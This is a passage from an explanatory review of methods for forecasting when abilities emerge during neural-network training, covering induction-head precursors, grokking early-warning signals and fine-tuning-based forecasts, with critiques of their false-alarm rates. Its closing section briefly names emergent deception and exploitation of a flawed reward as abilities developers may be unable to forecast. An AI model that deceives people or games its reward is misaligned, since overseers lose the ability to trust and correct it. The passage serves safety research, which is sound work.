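The fixed window failed when Howe changed the speed of learning. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and copying 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But the alarm came at a nearly constant fraction of the time it took to learn copying, with a median of 84% and a range of 74% to 90% over 80 runs. Under Howe's new rule, the model should therefore learn copying at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm.

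This rule passed a blind test in all five runs at a new learning rate, but the test was easy because the predicted window was wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, the window runs from about 6,100 to 7,500, which covers most of the spread among the original 30 seeds. The actual ratios are stronger evidence, since they ranged from 1.16 to 1.23, close to the expected 1.19. Nobody has explained why the alarm comes at about this fraction of the way to the transition.

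The result for batch size is also hard to reconcile with the formula from Aoyama and colleagues. Under that formula, halving the batch size delays copying by only 29%. But if the alarm in Howe's networks still came about 84% of the way to copying, the time before copying began must have roughly doubled. The exponents in the formula probably depend on the data and the network.

Researchers can calculate this progress measure, the previous-token head's score, during a new training run because earlier work had already identified the head. Many other progress measures require an analysis of the finished network.

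### A language built to cause false alarms

Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the ability never appears. Howe made some by removing all repetition from the training text, which leaves nothing to copy, and others by using one-layer networks. The alarm did not go off in any of the 10 runs without repetition or the 5 runs with one-layer networks.

However, the 10 runs without repetition weren't a hard test. In that language, the next token depended only on the current one, so attending to the preceding token was useful only for copying. The highest previous-token score in these runs was 0.061, well below the threshold.

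So Howe designed a second language, in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. In this language, a network benefits from a previous-token head even if it never learns to copy. Howe trained 10 networks on it under conditions that made copying impossible, and the alarm went off in all 10, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Ordinary text resembles the second language more than the first. In "New York City", "City" depends on both words before it, and Hoogland and colleagues found that a small language model learned common phrases of three or four tokens before it formed induction heads. A previous-token head in a real language model is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model will go on to learn copying.

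To fix this, Howe requires two signs at the same check: the previous-token head and a small measurable gain on repeated text. The gain alone also misfired, in 2 of the 10 runs in which copying was possible. The combination raised no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and ranked the 10 successful runs in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen the combination before seeing these runs.

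The paper calls its false-alarm rates "certified", which is too strong. It reports no false alarms from the appropriate rule in 33 blocked runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level. For the 10 blocked runs in the second language alone, it could be as high as 26%.

### The precursor in public checkpoints

In the Pythia runs, the previous-token head clearly appeared before copying did. At 1.07 billion tokens, its score was 0.37, and the models had no advantage on repeated text. One checkpoint later, the best prefix-matching score was 0.93 and the copying advantage was 9.7 nats. In OLMo at 8 billion tokens, the previous-token score was 0.43 while copying was still weak. In OLMo 2 at 1 billion tokens, the score was 0.22 and the model didn't copy at all, but it did at the next checkpoint tested, 21 billion tokens.

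This agreement across three model families makes it unlikely that the order is a quirk of small artificial tasks. But the order follows from the mechanism anyway, since an induction head depends on the output of a previous-token head. A forecast must also include the length of the wait, and the checkpoints are too far apart to measure it. In OLMo 2, copying could have appeared at any point in a 20-billion-token interval.

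The 84% ratio from the small networks doesn't seem to carry over to all of these models. Howe reports that the precursor appeared between one and eight checkpoints before the transition in the Pythia runs. Pythia's early checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a precursor eight checkpoints ahead must have appeared within the first few per cent of the steps leading up to the transition.

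The public runs can't test forecasts for individual seeds either. All five Pythia runs used the same settings and learned to copy by the same checkpoint, which leaves no differences in timing to predict.

### Early-warning signals for grokking

Several groups have looked for signals of grokking that don't require knowing which circuit will form. The earliest of these signals comes from Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic tables with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps. To do this, they filtered out the slow downward trend and calculated the energy of what was left:

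$$\int |\mathcal{F}(L)(\omega)|^2\,d\omega$$

where $\mathcal{F}(L)$ is the Fourier transform of the filtered loss, which splits it into waves of different frequencies $\omega$.

A map of this energy across the different settings resembled a map of accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. In one of Notsawo and colleagues' runs, accuracy on new examples became nearly perfect only at around step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would save a lot of computation. But the resemblance does not show how often a forecast based on the signal would be wrong. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the final accuracy, so the signal may mostly be identifying good settings. Notsawo and colleagues also count every run that generalises as grokking, even without much delay. Their signal predicts whether a network will generalise, but not when.

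They fitted a separate curve for timing. The step at which the network generalises follows $ar^{-\gamma}+b$, where $r$ is the fraction of the table used for training. Žunkovič and Ilievski had predicted this form. Like the formula for induction heads, it gives a single transition time for each set-up.

Wang and colleagues track the probabilities that a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples, and raise an alarm when a simple linear model stops describing how those probabilities change. Their main test included 5 runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, so it could measure false alarms. The signal ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one about 93% of the time, but with the threshold they had fixed in advance, 6 of its 10 alarms were false.

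The median lead for the correct alarms was 1,068 steps, with an uncertainty range from 142 to 2,426. A lower threshold caught all 5 grokking runs but raised false alarms in 11 of the other 12. A higher threshold reduced the false alarms to 3 but caught only 2 of the 5. On another group of seeds, the original threshold missed every run that grokked. Wang and colleagues therefore present the signal as a way to find periods worth inspecting and don't claim it is a general predictor.

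Another signal measures curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes from place to place. In Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the measure comes from taking two training steps, on batches $A$ and $B$, in both possible orders:

$$D = \frac{\|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|}$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ stands for the weights after a step on $A$ and then one on $B$, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the gradients didn't depend on the weights, the order of the steps wouldn't matter and $D$ would be zero. The alarm goes off when $D$ exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value.

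Xu tested this on SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on Dyck, where it counts how many brackets are open. The alarm came before grokking in nearly all of the Dyck runs and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked; the twelfth had no alarm. At the lowest learning rates, the time between the alarm and grokking was more than 95% of the total time.

Such a long lead is less useful than it sounds, because the time of the alarm hardly indicates the time of the event. These runs differ only in their seed within each task:

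| Task | Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Dyck | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Dyck | 13,500 | 29,000 |

In the three Dyck runs, networks with earlier alarms grokked later. Xu fits a power law relating lead time to the time of grokking, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for SCAN. But lead time is the time of grokking minus the time of the alarm, and the alarm usually comes very early. The law therefore largely relates the time of grokking to itself, and it can't be used to predict when a network will grok unless that time is already known.

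The paper's claim of no false positives in six control runs has a similar problem. The claim means that none of the controls grokked, but a false positive is an alarm in a run that doesn't grok. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature rose 30- to 50-fold in such controls, enough to meet the tenfold part of the alarm rule.

Xu removed the part of each gradient that pointed outside the main directions of learning, which delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This suggests that movement outside those directions matters for grokking, but it doesn't make the forecast of when grokking will occur more precise.

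Howe reports that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral indicators of transitions in four settings but gave neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. Howe's own experiments show why these figures matter. In a set of 466 grokking runs, a spectral signal that needed no knowledge of the task seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It then failed a test that Howe had specified in advance, because it also went off in runs that never generalised. The signal had mostly been detecting the interventions that Howe used to speed up or slow down grokking.

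A combination of signals did better on new seeds from the same experiment, with a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. But when Howe trained the combination on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, the advance warning disappeared. The combination had avoided false alarms by relying on features such as the overall size of the weights, and the interventions changed how those features relate to grokking. A developer who tunes an alarm on one training recipe and then changes the recipe could have the same problem.

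### Predicting larger models by fine-tuning smaller ones

Developers often want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they pay to train it. If every existing model scores no better than guessing, the curve of scores is flat, and extending it can't predict when scores will rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution. Fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples makes it appear in still weaker ones.

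They describe a model's score as a function of its loss $L$ in pretraining:

$$\text{score} = A\max(E-L,\,0) + B$$

The score stays at the guessing level $B$ until the loss falls to $E$, and then rises with slope $A$. With $D$ examples for fine-tuning, the turning point follows

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The researchers fine-tune small models on different numbers of examples, fit a curve to the results, and extend it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicts the loss at which a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

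Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly released models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints with 3 billion weights, which scored at or near the guessing level on all four tasks, and compared the forecast with checkpoints of 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true turning point. By leaving out the later small checkpoints, they also measured how much further training compute could go before the ability appeared:

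| Task | Compute at the turning point relative to the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

Because the formula uses loss instead of model size, developers can use checkpoints from a single run in place of separate models. The same method could therefore forecast when an ability will appear later in that run, if they can predict the loss, which is usually the easy part.

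These are good results for a problem that had no earlier solution, but they come from one family of models whose larger members had already been trained. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though a forecast from earlier checkpoints had succeeded. The method also gives a single turning point, while runs near the threshold that differ only in their seed can end up with or without the ability. Even a perfect estimate might therefore not be enough to predict whether one expensive run will gain it.

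The tolerance of 0.1 nats can also be generous. Snell and colleagues made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved. They predicted a turning point at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. Reaching that loss would take a model with about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. If 0.15 nats corresponds to more than a fourfold increase in size, an error of 0.1 nats could easily mean a factor of two in size. Checking this forecast would require training a larger model on the same data.

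OpenAI reported predicting some abilities from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, but those models already scored above chance. Snell and colleagues say their own forecasts, made from models with about four times less compute, fall far short of that range and may not give enough warning where the stakes are high. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a transition inside the model or only brings out an ability that is already there.

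More recent methods try to get a usable signal from small models without fine-tuning them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two, PassUntil and rBridge. PassUntil estimates very small chances of success by sampling many answers, so it can detect improvement while the score on an ordinary test is still zero. rBridge measures a small model's loss on the answer, giving more weight to the tokens that matter in a stronger model's reasoning. Because rBridge requires a stronger model that can already do the task, it is better suited to choosing training data than to predicting a new ability.

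Small models alone can't validate a forecast of this kind. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that small models have predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights using 1,000 times less compute. But it identifies emergent behaviour as a particular difficulty, and argues that researchers must run further experiments at the larger scale to check whether a prediction holds there.

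### Abilities that nobody has named

All the successful forecasts concern an ability specified in advance. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and the rule for copying requires a precursor that researchers have already identified. A developer may have neither for deception or for a new way to exploit a flawed reward. The signals for grokking come closer to a general alarm because some of them don't depend on the task, but they would indicate only that something is about to change. A large language model probably goes through many small transitions, so an alarm that responded to all of them would go off constantly.

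Even for a named ability, developers of the largest models would struggle to repeat Howe's procedure. It requires many runs with different seeds to set the window, and these developers usually have only one run at full size. It also requires runs in which the ability can't develop. Howe argues that developers could in principle produce these at any scale, for example by removing the training signal that the ability depends on. For copying, that meant removing repeated text. It is much less clear what to remove for an ability such as writing malicious software, because ordinary programming examples may teach most of the same skills.
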